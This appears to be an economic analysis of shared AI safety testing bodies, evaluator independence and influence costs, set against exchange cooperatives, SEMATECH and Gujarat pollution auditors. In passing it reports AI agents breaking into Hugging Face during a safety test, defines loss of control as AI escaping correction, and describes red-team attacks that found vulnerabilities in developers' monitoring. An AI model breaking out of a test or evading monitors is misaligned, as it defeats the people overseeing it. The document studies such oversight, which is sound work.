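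Pirrong thought that differences between members' interests could explain why exchanges were non-profit. Suppose a large broker makes 90 trades and a small one makes 10, and a for-profit exchange charges them $1 a trade and splits the proceeds equally. The large broker pays $90 and the small one pays $10, but each gets back $50. The large broker will prefer a non-profit exchange, which has no surplus to distribute. Large developers might want a shared safety body to stay non-profit for the same reason, even if it could sell its tests to outsiders.

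### What happened to the stock exchanges

Exchanges are a natural test of Hart and Moore's theory because so many changed ownership. *Marketplace Platforms or Exchanges*, a conference paper, describes how the major stock and derivatives exchanges turned from non-profit cooperatives into listed companies over about fifty years, while their market became more fragmented. In *Changes in the Ownership and Governance of Securities Exchanges*, Steil (2002) reported substantial changes over the previous five years, particularly in Europe. Surveys at the time found that a large majority of the world's exchanges hoped to "demutualize", though Steil thought the concept was still hazy.

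The timing fits the theory. Competition was weak while members owned the exchanges. The New York Stock Exchange had not changed its number of members since 1929, and Pirrong found that its memberships were worth well over twice its assets. People were evidently paying for the right to trade there, which would have been worth little if a rival exchange had been just as good. As competition grew, exchanges gave up member ownership.

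But electronic trading arrived at about the same time. A floor trader's skills and reputation were worth most on her own exchange, so an outside owner could have raised her fees knowing that she would lose by leaving. Pirrong saw member ownership as protection against this. Electronic trading reduced the need for that protection, and some of the new computerised exchanges were for-profit from the start. Hansmann's rule about the costs of ownership would also predict conversion. A stronger test would compare exchanges that faced similar competition but whose members' interests were skewed differently, to see which converted first.

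A single shared safety body would be more like the old exchanges, because its members would have few alternatives. In that case, Hart and Moore's results support member ownership if developers rank their options similarly, but support it much less if a few developers care far more than the rest.

### What AI developers disagree about

Frontier developers differ in at least four ways that should affect what they want tested. Most of what follows is inference from how the companies make money, since few have published what they would want from a common programme.

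OpenAI and Anthropic depend mainly on their models for income, while Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta have other large businesses that would survive a bad year in AI. A month's delay to a release therefore hurts a specialised laboratory more, so such a laboratory is likely to prefer quick tests with predictable deadlines. A diversified company can wait longer, but it puts models into products such as email and office software, so it has more use for tests of whether a malicious document can hijack an AI assistant.

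Closed models run on computers that the developer controls or supervises, so the developer can block a jailbreak for everyone once somebody finds it. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so it cannot recall the model, and users can retrain it to remove its safeguards. Before release, the developer therefore needs to know what the model could do after hostile retraining. The Frontier Model Forum's scale for rating jailbreaks has limited use for this developer, because a user who can remove the safeguards needs no jailbreak. Research on preventing weight theft is even less useful to it, because anyone can already download the weights.

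Some developers have invested in their rivals, as Google and Amazon have in Anthropic and Microsoft has in OpenAI. Suppose a strict test would cost one developer 100 and move 40 of that to a competitor that owns 15% of it. The competitor would lose 15 as an investor and gain 40 as a rival, so it would favour the test. With a 50% stake, it would lose 50 and still gain only 40, so it would oppose the test. Such stakes affect developers' preferences about how strict the tests should be, which companies to test first and who should see the results. They also mean that two votes on a board may not be independent.

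Finally, the risks affect developers unequally. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run large cloud services, so AI-enabled cyberattacks threaten their own systems and customers. A biological weapon would mostly harm the public and would affect developers mainly through lawsuits, new laws and lost trust. Loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' instructions and escape correction, is a more immediate concern for companies that run many autonomous agents. 李 recounts that a group of OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a safety test.

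| Difference | Likely priorities on one side | Likely priorities on the other |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised or diversified | Specialised: fast tests with fixed deadlines | Diversified: tests of models inside existing products |
| Closed or open-weight | Closed: jailbreaks, monitoring, theft of weights | Open-weight: abilities after hostile retraining, before release |
| Investor in a rival or not | Investor: tests that spare the company it partly owns | Non-investor: equal treatment and restricted access to results |
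| Exposure to risk | Cloud provider: cyberattacks | Heavy user of agents: loss of control |

Three developers with different exposures may be unable to agree on a first priority. Suppose a cloud provider ranks cyber testing first, biology second and loss of control third. An open-weight developer ranks biology first, then loss of control, then cyber. A laboratory that relies on agents ranks loss of control first, then cyber, then biology. In pairwise votes, cyber beats biology, biology beats loss of control, and loss of control beats cyber, each by two to one. Whichever priority they choose, two of the three developers would prefer another, so the order in which the chair puts the options to a vote can decide the result.

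Companies can avoid such disputes by choosing their partners. The three developers planning the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) all keep their leading models closed, and they did not expect to assess Meta or developers of open models in the first round. This should make agreement easier, though some people in the industry worry that competitors, especially developers of open models, will struggle to take part in setting the standards. Bringing in more of the industry would be difficult. 李 reports that the earlier plan for a public-private regulator stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. Nvidia sells chips to AI developers, so it benefits from fast development whichever developer is ahead.

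### SEMATECH

American chip makers faced a similar choice in the 1980s, when they were losing ground to Japanese competitors. In 1987 and 1988, fourteen of them formed SEMATECH, a consortium for research on semiconductor manufacturing. Irwin and Klenow (1996) describe its funding and staffing in *High-tech R&D subsidies*. Each member paid 1% of its semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million a year. The US Department of Defense could match this with up to $100 million, for an annual budget of about $200 million. Members also sent their own engineers to SEMATECH's facility in Austin, Texas, where they made up about 220 of the 400 technical staff.

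The limits on dues favoured big companies. A firm with sales of $50 million paid 2% of its sales, while one with sales of $3 billion paid 0.5%. Executives at smaller firms such as Cypress Semiconductor said their companies could not afford the dues or spare their best engineers for a year. These firms might also have had little influence over the research if they had joined.

At first SEMATECH bought manufacturing equipment, experimented with it and passed what it learned to its members. One early aim was to narrow the lines on a chip from 0.80 microns to 0.25. Around 1990 it began to pay equipment suppliers to develop better machines instead. It spent about $130 million of its $233 million budget on these projects in 1991, up from under $30 million in 1989.

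SEMATECH's members had suppliers in common. A chip maker may not want to reveal how it makes its best product, but it gains if the machines it buys become more reliable. But LSI Logic and Micron announced in January 1992 that they were leaving, and Harris followed a year later. All three complained that SEMATECH had drifted from developing advanced manufacturing processes towards giving money to equipment companies.

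The members that stayed did not benefit equally either. Flamm and Wang's *SEMATECH Revisited* cites a study by John Horrigan of how share prices responded to SEMATECH's technical announcements. Companies that used their chips in their own computers and other systems, such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard, gained strongly, while specialist chip makers such as Intel gained little. Yet Intel believed that SEMATECH had saved it $200–300 million, in return for about $17 million a year. Investors may have already expected the savings, or Intel may have overestimated them.

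### Did members do less research, or waste less?

Irwin and Klenow compared Sematech members' spending on research and development with that of other American semiconductor firms from 1970 to 1993, allowing for each firm's usual level of spending, its age and conditions in each year. Their sample of 71 firms included only six of the fourteen members. They estimated that membership reduced research spending, including dues, by about 1.4% of sales, or roughly $300 million a year for the members in the sample.

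Irwin and Klenow considered two accounts of what SEMATECH was for. If it committed members to research that each would otherwise have left to its rivals, their research spending should have risen. If it let members share research that they had been duplicating, their spending should have fallen. Irwin and Klenow concluded that the second account fitted better. They added that the government has no reason to subsidise a consortium for sharing research, because the savings are reason enough for companies to form one.

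Their model also shows why some members might leave. If fourteen equal members each contribute 1% of sales and the government doubles the total, the pool is worth 28% of one member's sales. A member then gains if each dollar in the pool replaces more than 1/28 of a dollar, or 3.6 cents, of its own research spending. A saving of 1.4% of sales after dues implies that each dollar replaces about 8.6 cents. Without the subsidy, the pool halves and the threshold rises to 7.1 cents, so a member that saves 5 cents per dollar would gain while the subsidy lasted and lose when it ended. Irwin and Klenow suggest that the pool may have replaced little of the research spending of the firms that left.

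A less favourable reading is that members did less research and relied on the consortium to make up for it. Spending would fall in either case. Productivity might have helped to distinguish the two explanations, but Irwin and Klenow's estimates of it were too imprecise. Members' profits rose by 5–7% of sales relative to other firms', but this is several times the estimated saving on research, so something else probably contributed.

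Flamm and Wang doubted that spending could settle the question. Companies that coordinate their research may spend less if little of it would have leaked to rivals anyway. Shared research can also make a company's own projects more attractive by halving the cost of the preliminary work. The company may then spend more even if it has no commitment to helping others.

Flamm and Wang also found errors in the original study. Irwin and Klenow had swapped two sets of results, and one estimate, printed as a fall of 1.04 percentage points, came out at 0.01 when Flamm and Wang reran it. A second estimate, a fall of 1.53 points, held up. Flamm and Wang then added 46 firms and extended the data to 1998, but the results remained unstable. They thought SEMATECH had probably reduced its members' research spending somewhat, but that this did not establish whether it deserved a subsidy.

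The best evidence that SEMATECH was useful is that its remaining members continued the programme after federal funding ended in 1996 and paid more than before, although they could have stopped paying. Dissatisfied companies had already left, so this is evidence only about the members for which the programme worked.

AI developers may find, as the chip makers did, that they agree most easily on things they all need but don't sell, such as secure test facilities, common measurements and qualified auditors. But duplicate safety tests may be less wasteful than duplicate chip experiments, because two teams that test the same model may catch different flaws. If a shared safety body led each developer to close its own testing team, the developers would spend less, but their models might be less safe.

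### The case for unlike members

Companies with different businesses are more likely to have different blind spots when they look for flaws in a model. A cloud provider sees attacks on its customers, and an open-weight developer sees what people do to a model once they can retrain it. Suppose two teams each miss 20 of 100 flaws. Together they would still miss 20 if they had the same blind spots, but only about 4 if their misses were unrelated.

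The members need different knowledge, but they can have the same interests. Hart and Moore's cooperative works best when members rank the options alike, and that result doesn't require them to have the same expertise. The ideal member is a developer that fears the same accidents as its partners but has a different view of how they might happen. Unfortunately, a developer's business tends to shape both its expertise and its interests, so members with different knowledge often have different interests too.

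Differing interests can still help protect the body from capture, in which one group gets it to serve that group's own ends. If three of five members are specialised laboratories that agree on everything, they win every vote. If no three agree on everything, the majority that supports stricter cyber tests will not be the same group of companies as the majority that supports faster results, so each member has to stay on good terms with the others.

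This protects the members from one another but does much less for outsiders. Brokers on the old exchanges had different costs and specialities, and they fought over the rules. Yet nearly all the exchanges enforced agreements among their members to keep commissions high, and these lasted until governments banned them. Developers that disagree about cyber and biology tests may likewise agree that the tests should not delay a release for long.

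## Who controls the body and its evaluators?

When the members of a shared safety body all want quick releases, the staff who run its tests may be the only people there with a reason to object. How far they can press an objection depends on who can appoint the board, set the budget, grant access to models, and publish results or act on them.

### How a member can get round an independent board

Suppose several developers set up a shared evaluation body and let a university and a consumer group choose its directors. (All figures in the worked examples below are invented.) The body is formally independent, but a member that wants to hide a flaw still has three ways to do it.

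A member developer can withhold money. If the body spends $40 million a year and one member pays $16 million of that, the director has to think about the next payment whenever she plans a test that member will dislike, even if nobody threatens her.

A developer can withhold access even from a well-funded body. It may provide only an old version of the model, allow only two days with the new one, or not share the records that show how the model behaved during training.

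A developer can allow every test and then refuse to let the report be published, or consent only after the model's release. Even a published report may change nothing if the developer alone decides whether to delay the model.

To tell the public about a flaw, the body needs money, access and the right to publish. Suppose it has a 90% chance of affording the right test, a 90% chance of seeing the model that contains the flaw, and a 90% chance of publishing in time. If these chances are independent, the public hears about 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 73% of flaws. If the chance of access falls to 10%, the public hears about only 8%, and even an unlimited budget would raise this only to 9%.

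The power to appoint the board matters mainly because a good board will try to secure the other three powers. That reason hardly applies at the Frontier Model Forum, because its members supply the board, the money and whatever information they choose to share.

### Staff who escape their members, and members who dominate their staff

In farm cooperatives, the usual control problem is that managers serve their own interests at the members' expense. The staff of a safety body could do the same by choosing tests that make good research papers, or by exaggerating a danger to bring in money. They could also take secrets to a competitor. Anthropic and OpenAI worried about this when they negotiated with outside evaluators in autumn 2026, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*.

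But people who have no vote in the body also depend on it. For them, the danger is that the members control the staff too well. Consider three possible tests, each costing $10 million:

| Test | Value to members | Value to the public | Total value | Would members pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An elegant experiment of little practical use | 2 | 3 | 5 | No |
| A test of protection against theft of models | 12 | 8 | 20 | Yes |
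| A test for harm to people who never use the models | 6 | 9 | 15 | No |

If the members decide, they rightly reject the elegant experiment, but they also reject the test for harm to outsiders, which is worth more than it costs. If the staff decide and would enjoy running all three projects, they run the test but also waste $10 million on the experiment. Giving the members more or less control only replaces one mistake with the other. To get all three decisions right, the body would need a decision-maker who counts the benefits to both members and outsiders and has no personal interest in spending the money.

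### An evaluator's choice

Suppose a developer hires an evaluator, which finds a serious flaw in a model. If the evaluator reports the flaw, there is a 50% chance that the developer will hire someone else in future and the evaluator will lose contracts worth 50, so its expected loss is 25. If it passes the model, there is a 10% chance that it will be found out and lose 100 through lawsuits and damage to its reputation, so its expected loss is 10. The evaluator is better off by 15 if it passes the model.

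Suppose an adverse report has probability r of losing the evaluator a client whose future fees are worth F, and a false pass has probability q of being exposed and incurring a penalty P. The evaluator is better off financially reporting honestly when the expected loss of fees, rF, is less than the expected penalty, qP.

| Arrangement | Expected loss from an adverse report | Expected loss from a false pass | What pays |
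|---|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses and pays | 25 | 10 | False pass, by 15 |
| Common pool assigns and pays | 0 | 10 | Honesty, by 10 |
| Developer chooses and pays, but repeat tests raise the chance of exposure to 30% | 25 | 30 | Honesty, by 5 |

The pool that pays evaluators also has to assign their work. If developers could still choose their own evaluators, a strict one would get fewer assignments and earn less in fees.

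A pool removes evaluators' reason to lie but doesn't give them a reason to work hard. If finding the flaw costs an evaluator 12 in effort, skipping the work saves more than the expected loss of 10 from being exposed. Repeat tests that raise the chance of exposure from 10% to 20% would double that expected loss to 20, making careful work worthwhile again.

The 25 may also be something other than money. An evaluator that charges nothing can still lose access to the next model, which may hurt a research organisation as much as losing fees would. Pooling fees would not prevent this if each developer could still decide which evaluators get access.

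### Environmental auditors in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested a very similar change in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. The Indian state of Gujarat required many industrial plants to have a private auditor measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the regulator on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose about half of the plants at random. For those plants, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid these auditors more for accurate readings. The other plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

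Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles. Independent measurements put the true share at 59%. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings lay just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit.

The plants responded by polluting less. Emissions fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, a modest amount compared with the differences between plants. The dirtiest plants accounted for most of the fall. They had the most to lose from an accurate reading, since the regulator could punish severe violations. The drop in emissions matters more than the change in the reports, because honest reports protect people only if plants act on them.

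The new system combined random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements, so nobody can tell from the main results how much each contributed. The experiment both removed the 25 and raised the 10 in the evaluator's choice.

AI evaluation lacks some of what made this work in Gujarat. An engineer can measure a chimney's emissions to find out whether an auditor lied, but researchers have no comparable way to check an evaluation of a model. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is hard to tell from a test how a model will behave elsewhere. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, thinks the results get less accurate as systems grow more complex. An evaluator that wrongly passes a model can therefore blame the state of the science, and its expected penalty may be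 well below 10. Gujarat also had hundreds of plants, whereas there are only a handful of frontier developers, so an evaluator that offends one may soon need that company's help.

### Who pays AI evaluators

A developer's funding can compromise a test well before anyone writes a report. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a non-profit that provides the public with data about AI, released FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The next month OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about 25% of them, while no earlier model had solved more than 2%. Epoch did not disclose that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark until after this announcement, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding.

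In January 2025, Epoch clarified that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems and could see both the problems and the solutions. Epoch was preparing another 50 whose solutions it would keep to itself. Its staff said OpenAI had promised verbally not to train models on the problems. They also admitted they should have pushed harder for the right to tell contributors about the funding, which their contract had kept them from disclosing.

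When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model solved about 10% of the problems. OpenAI had tested a different version with more computing power, and the set of problems had also changed, so this result does not show that OpenAI cheated. But OpenAI had access to the test as well as the model, and outsiders had to take its word that it had not misused the answers.

METR, the evaluation non-profit that Beth Barnes founded, is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. It accepts no money from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier developers. Its rule on employee donations used to be looser. In an old fundraising post, Barnes wrote that METR would take money from individual employees other than senior decision-makers, as long as these gifts made up less than half of its funding. She added that METR was "definitely not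 immune from conflicting incentives".

METR raised about $71 million in commitments from donors in the six months to August 2026, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024 (CNBC, 2026). It therefore does not have to weigh the loss of a fee when it evaluates a developer. But developers could still punish METR by withdrawing the large amounts of free model use they give it, or by denying it access to anything unreleased.

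So far, there is little sign that AI developers have cut off evaluators for criticising them. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that the section on automated research in an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticised the small sample and vague questions of a survey Anthropic had relied on. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR better access than it gave any other evaluator. This is good evidence that criticism need not end a relationship. But it may apply only to METR, because shutting out the best-known evaluator in the field would attract attention, while a company could drop a small testing firm without anyone noticing.

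Apollo Research, another evaluator, takes the opposite view of fees and generally asks developers to pay a fair market price, because it wants evaluation to grow into an established industry. It refuses any payment that depends on the outcome, and it accepts no miscellaneous grants or investments from the organisations it evaluates. These rules stop a developer from buying the result of the current test, but they do less to limit the influence that comes from an evaluator's hope of another contract.

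Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, described that worry to CNBC from the auditor's side: "Is my business going to dry up?" A large firm has less to fear from losing one client, but it may have other business with the developer. Anthropic named Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator and is paying for the work directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture and Anthropic have also run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

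Anthropic's own standard for evaluators also rules out financial dependence, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. The company has defended paying Accenture by saying that the work is urgent and that there is no settled way to fund it. In the long run, it wants the money to come from a common pool or governments.

### What embedded evaluators may see and publish

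Developers used to describe most outside tests themselves. In 2025 OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it reported outside assessors' findings "where possible and relevant" in its system cards, the documents it publishes with new models. This leaves OpenAI to judge which findings are relevant.

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic promised to embed evaluators in the company and give them the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman soon made a similar promise for OpenAI, including "employee-like access".

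Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports and only removed confidential information. Confidentiality is a real difficulty for the companies, because the details of how they trained a model can be both a trade secret and the best evidence of whether the model is dangerous.

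On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had desks, company computers and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR may publicly object to a redaction without revealing what was removed. This arrangement still lets a developer withhold a fact, but makes it hard to do so secretly.

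Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three levels of access for outside evaluators. Evaluators at the lowest level need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the second see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can dispute. The third adds access like an employee's, and only METR has it so far.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Here are the main terms announced for these four and for two of Anthropic's evaluators:

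| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a risk report | Narrow scope; Anthropic must approve publication |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether safeguards would detect this | Four months; OpenAI selects which staff it may interview |
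| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | That run only, with a possible second study of monitoring |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings |

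Apollo's terms with OpenAI, which thezvi quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, show how a developer can control publication through access. Apollo cannot publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information but cannot object merely because a finding is unfavourable. These terms are much better than a veto, but they still give OpenAI a lot of say over what counts as evidence.

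Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, noted that none of the four evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages. She told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two seemed able to talk to employees, and that such conversations help evaluators discover what they have missed. OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators, and that they may ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

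Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) was harsher and objected that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but OpenAI's own announcement supports part of the criticism, since it acknowledges in a footnote that METR's assignment was narrower than the one METR had proposed. thezvi also points out that none of the four assignments covers whether OpenAI keeps its own safety promises.

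Goodfire's role looks more like technical help than an audit. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as calling its own researchers the "primary audience" for the work. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had refused. This doesn't make Goodfire's findings wrong, but a possible buyer has a different relationship with an evaluator than an ordinary client does.

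Access has produced useful results where evaluators had time to use it. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring, and METR reported several new vulnerabilities in March 2026. A similar three-week study of OpenAI's monitoring, which METR carried out with a Redwood researcher and published in October, also found new vulnerabilities. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack had been more hurried. Two METR staff and a Redwood researcher spent six days on site and gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than human researchers'.

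Anthropic and OpenAI each chose their own evaluators. Anthropic has given METR most of the power to publish, while OpenAI has kept tighter control over what its assessors can see. None of the announced terms lets an evaluator delay a release.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR.

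Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was part of his job, and that OpenAI gave him no details and put nothing in writing. He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that researchers were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had talked too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property. The Indian Express article *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) also quotes Wang, who called the dismissals a warning to everyone else at the company who works closely with outsiders.

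OpenAI gave a different account. It said a thorough investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that it had discovered "a significant breach of trust" beyond what their open letter described. It denied dismissing anyone for raising concerns and said it encouraged critical debate about safety. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* prints the statement, in which OpenAI's research leaders also praised the three for their willingness to challenge ideas. The leaders declined to discuss individual cases.

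The Wall Street Journal reported that the dismissals concerned confidential information allegedly shared with an outside safety organisation. According to thezvi in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, OpenAI maintained that the misconduct went further. Neither side has published evidence that would settle the dispute. OpenAI may have good reasons for keeping personnel matters private, but its silence leaves outsiders unable to tell whether the leak was serious or an excuse for the dismissals.

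Later events count somewhat against one of Korbak and Balesni's fears, that OpenAI would use the dismissals to pull away from METR. Within weeks METR published its study of OpenAI's monitoring, and in November the two signed a new agreement, though for a narrower study than METR wanted.

The dismissals could still make evaluation harder, whoever is right. Evaluators depend on employees to tell them which records to ask for. Balesni said that former colleagues were afraid to speak and feared that the company would search their phones. An employee who isn't sure what she may say faces a choice much like the evaluator's, since she could lose her job by saying too much but risks almost nothing by saying too little. Clear written rules would reduce that risk. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, and Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with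 METR's team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks.

### When rivals test each other

Rival developers already have the expertise that outside evaluators struggle to recruit. In June and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own alignment tests on each other's models in simulated settings, with some safeguards switched off. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* reports that Anthropic found no extreme misbehaviour in any model, and that OpenAI's o3 behaved better than Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 on most measures. OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than comparable Claude models to help with harmful requests.

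Anthropic published a result unflattering to one of its own leading models, which suggests that rivals can test each other fairly. But both companies had volunteered for a pilot that would make them look responsible, and little money depended on the result. If a bad report could delay a competitor's launch, the tester would have more reason to exaggerate.

Companies that test each other repeatedly could be tempted to play down each other's safety problems instead of exaggerating them. Suppose an exaggerated report brings the tester 20 in new business and costs the other company 30. In a single exchange, each company does better by exaggerating, whatever the other does, so each ends up with 20 − 30 = −10. If they expect to test each other every year, both may learn to play down the problems they find and end up with zero. Both companies are then better off, but the public gets unreliable reports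 in either case.

Elon Musk proposed in September 2026 that competing developers test one another's models before release. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were meanwhile negotiating a narrower, legally binding agreement. Each would test the other's commercially available models for weaknesses and promise not to keep the other's data. Testing only these models avoids the worst problem of secrecy, because anyone can already buy access to them, but the tests would come too late to influence the original release.

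### Pooled bodies, hired auditors and governments

A shared safety body can look for the same flaw in several developers' models without revealing one company's secrets to another. The closest working example is MLCommons, an industry consortium that tests AI systems. It runs its AILuminate safety tests privately and withholds some questions so that developers can't prepare for them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a confidential biosecurity test that used secure computation. The computation took just over a minute, and researchers at Google DeepMind confirmed that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". With FrontierMath, by contrast, OpenAI owned the questions and could read most of the answers.

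This works for a fixed list of questions, but an evaluator that wants to know whether a developer trained a model to deceive people has to read records and talk to staff, and computation can't remove the need to trust it with secrets. A pooled body would hold all its members' secrets, making it an attractive target for thieves. Even METR had two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other they probed its systems, though METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

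Hired auditors can restrict which of their staff see each developer's confidential information. METR (2026), which does not charge developers but also handles such information, sorts it into six levels of confidentiality. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the embedded team sees. These restrictions limit leaks but also make it harder to notice that two developers have the same flaw.

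A government tester doesn't need a developer's fees and may know things about weapons and foreign spies that no private evaluator does, but it can still lack access to models. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company's arrangements with the American and British testing institutes as voluntary agreements. Anthropic decided in September 2026 not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the British institute before release, the first time that a major model had skipped this step, according to Fladgate. The institute had no legal power to insist. A government may also want a domestic company to win for political reasons, so its tests aren't necessarily impartial.

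| Tester | Expertise | Access | Secrecy | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival developer | Very high | Easy for released models, hard before release | Poor for unreleased models | No fees at stake, but a commercial interest in the result |
| Pooled body | High if it can match developers' pay | Depends on what members grant | Can hide tests from developers, but holds many companies' secrets | Safer from any one member than from all of them together |
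| Auditor hired by the developer | Varies widely | As deep as the contract allows | Contracts can restrict leaks and also findings | Weak if the developer chooses and pays |
| Government | Strong on national security, less certain on new models | Voluntary unless the law requires it | Can handle classified material | Free of fees, but exposed to politics |

No tester is best in every respect, so it makes sense to match the tester to the work. Rivals are well placed to attack models already on sale, and a pooled body can run hidden tests on everyone's models. Inspecting a developer's training records requires an evaluator who can stay for months and can offend the developer without being removed.

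Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that bank examiners answer to the regulator and the bank cannot remove them for finding too many problems, whereas METR's team is inside Anthropic because Anthropic invited it.

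## What does it cost when members lobby for favourable rules?

A developer that cannot pick its own evaluator can still try to change the evaluator's rules. It might press a shared safety body to test only the most capable models, or to adopt a test that the developer's own models pass. Economists call the losses from such pressure influence costs.

Milgrom and Roberts (1990), whose idea Cook borrowed for his list of problems in farm cooperatives, included three costs:

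- the time, effort and ingenuity that people spend trying to sway a decision;
- the harm from worse decisions, which can follow when lobbying succeeds or when people hide or distort what they know;
- the harm from restrictions meant to limit lobbying, such as slower procedures or less contact between the people who decide and the people affected.

These costs arise only where someone has discretion over a decision, so a new authority can create them. Late in 1980 Tenneco, then America's largest conglomerate, bought Houston Oil and Minerals and planned to run it as a separate business. Within a year it had lost 34% of Houston's managers and 25% of its exploration staff. Houston had paid its key people large bonuses, but a Tenneco executive insisted on the same pay standard for everyone. Milgrom and Roberts suspect that Tenneco's executives saw a chance to cut costs, or that employees in other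 divisions wanted the same bonuses. Before the purchase, nobody at Tenneco had much power over Houston's pay.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum have little reason to argue over its voluntary scale for rating jailbreaks, but they would have good reason to dispute every category if a high rating could keep a product off the market.

Milgrom and Roberts explain why a safety body would find it hard to keep a promise to ignore lobbying. Suppose the body refuses to hear complaints about a new test, and a member then shows that the test mistakes ordinary debugging for a cyberattack. The body would be foolish to keep the test. Members know this, so they prepare complaints despite the promise.

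### Three members and one threshold

Suppose a shared safety body has to choose the score at which a model needs extra testing. Each of its three members wants a different threshold, and would gain $90 million if the body chose its threshold and nothing otherwise. (All figures in the worked examples are invented.) In the economist Gordon Tullock's standard model of such contests, a member's chance of winning equals its share of all the money spent on lobbying.

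If a member spends x and the other two spend S between them, its expected gain in millions is

90x/(x + S) − x

The member will keep spending until another dollar adds only a dollar to its expected winnings, which happens when 90S/(x + S)<sup>2</sup> = 1. The three members are alike, so they all spend the same amount and S = 2x. The condition then becomes 180x/9x<sup>2</sup> = 1, so x = 20.

Each member therefore spends 20, so together they spend 60 competing for 90. Each has a one-in-three chance of winning, so it expects a net gain of 30 − 20 = 10. If they drew lots instead, each could expect 30. But no member gains by changing its spending alone. If the others still spend 20 each, a member that spends 10 expects only 8, and one that spends 30 expects 8.6.

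With n members and a stake of V, each spends (n − 1)V/n<sup>2</sup>:

| Members | Stake | Each spends | Total spent | Expected gain of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90 | 22.5 | 45 | 22.5 |
| 3 | 90 | 20 | 60 | 10 |
| 5 | 90 | 14.4 | 72 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 90 | 8.1 | 81 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 30 | 6.7 | 20 | 3.3 |

As membership grows, each member spends less but the group spends more. When the stake shrinks from 90 to 30, spending falls in proportion.

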